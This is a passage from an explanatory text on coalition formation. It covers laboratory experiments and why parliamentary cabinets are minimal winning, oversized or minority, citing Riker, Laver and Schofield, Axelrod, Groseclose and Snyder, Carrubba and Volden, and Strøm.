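Group loyalty can also affect the choice of coalition partners. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* reports that laboratory participants given a shared identity favoured one another over a minority player when dividing money. It also finds some evidence that minority players had less bargaining power.

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* finds in the laboratory that few players join a coalition whose members must take full account of one another's benefits when outsiders also benefit from its work. The calculations about environmental treaties predict this result.

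### Cabinets of every size

Parliaments offer a test with much larger stakes. When no party has a majority, several parties usually have to agree before a government can take office. Riker's principle implies that they should form a minimal winning cabinet, one that would lose its majority if any party left. An oversized cabinet includes at least one party it doesn't need for a majority, while the parties in a minority cabinet hold fewer than half the seats.

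Michael Laver and Norman Schofield, in *Multiparty Government* (1990), counted the cabinets that formed in twelve European countries between 1945 and 1987 when no party had a majority. About 39% were minimal winning, 24% oversized and 37% minority. The count is old, and many European parliaments have since become more divided, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a general law that parties leave out every partner they don't need.

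To show even a tendency toward minimal winning cabinets, the 39% share must be higher than chance would produce. Five parties of equal size can form 31 cabinets, of which 10 are minimal winning, 6 oversized and 15 minority, so a cabinet drawn at random would be minimal winning 32% of the time. Real parties differ in size, so the proper benchmark varies from one parliament to another, but 39% is not far above 32%.

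The case for small cabinets is strongest if parties want only ministries. Coalition partners usually divide ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they bring, so an unneeded partner takes some without adding any. Oversized cabinets exist, which suggests that the extra partner brings some other benefit.

One possibility is agreement on policy. Robert Axelrod argued in 1970 that parties look for partners next to them on the political spectrum. Suppose the parties from left to right have 30, 8, 22 and 40 of 100 seats. The first and third together have a majority of 52, but any compromise between them will probably be close to the second party's position. If they include that party, they give up some ministries but little in policy.

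In other cases the extra party is needed because half the seats are not enough. Until 1992 a third of the members of Finland's parliament could delay an ordinary law until after the next election, so a government with a bare majority could not be sure of passing its programme. Changes to Belgium's constitution require two thirds of the votes. Researchers who use half the seats as the quota will classify cabinets in such countries as oversized even when they need every party.

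A third explanation is insurance against defection. Riker allowed for this when parties are unsure who will support them, but Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed in 1996 that it can also apply under perfect information. Suppose a leader pays members of a 101-seat parliament for their votes, and a rival may then spend up to W to defeat the bill. With 51 supporters, the rival needs to win over only one, so each must receive W, for a total of 51W. If all 101 support the bill, the rival must win over 51 of them, so W/51 each is enough, for a total of about 1.98W. The fifty extra votes therefore make the majority much cheaper to hold. In the earlier majority game with 101 players, stability required the same multiple of the prize.

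Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden apply a related idea to parties that support one another's bills over a whole term. A party whose own bill has passed may be tempted to leave before it has to vote for the others. In a minimal winning cabinet, a single departure ends the government's majority, while a spare partner lets the exchange continue. In a 2004 comparison of several explanations across 24 parliamentary democracies, they found the most support for their own.

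Minority cabinets need a different explanation, because parties stay out of a majority they could help to form. Kaare Strøm argued in 1990 that this can be sensible, because a party outside the government may still shape laws through parliamentary committees and avoids the blame that voters often attach to governing parties. He found minority cabinets more common where the opposition had more influence. A party that stays out by choice resembles the free-riders in games with externalities more than the player left out of the lunch.

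Cabinet data cannot show which of these motives explains a particular case. Researchers can observe seats and ministries, but they have to guess what each possible coalition would have been worth to its members. A small cabinet might have left out a party because it would have added little, or because the cabinet's members disliked its policies. The data also do not show whether leaving a party out lowered the parties' combined payoff. Measuring that would require putting ministries and policies on a single scale for every party, a problem experimenters avoid by paying everyone in money.
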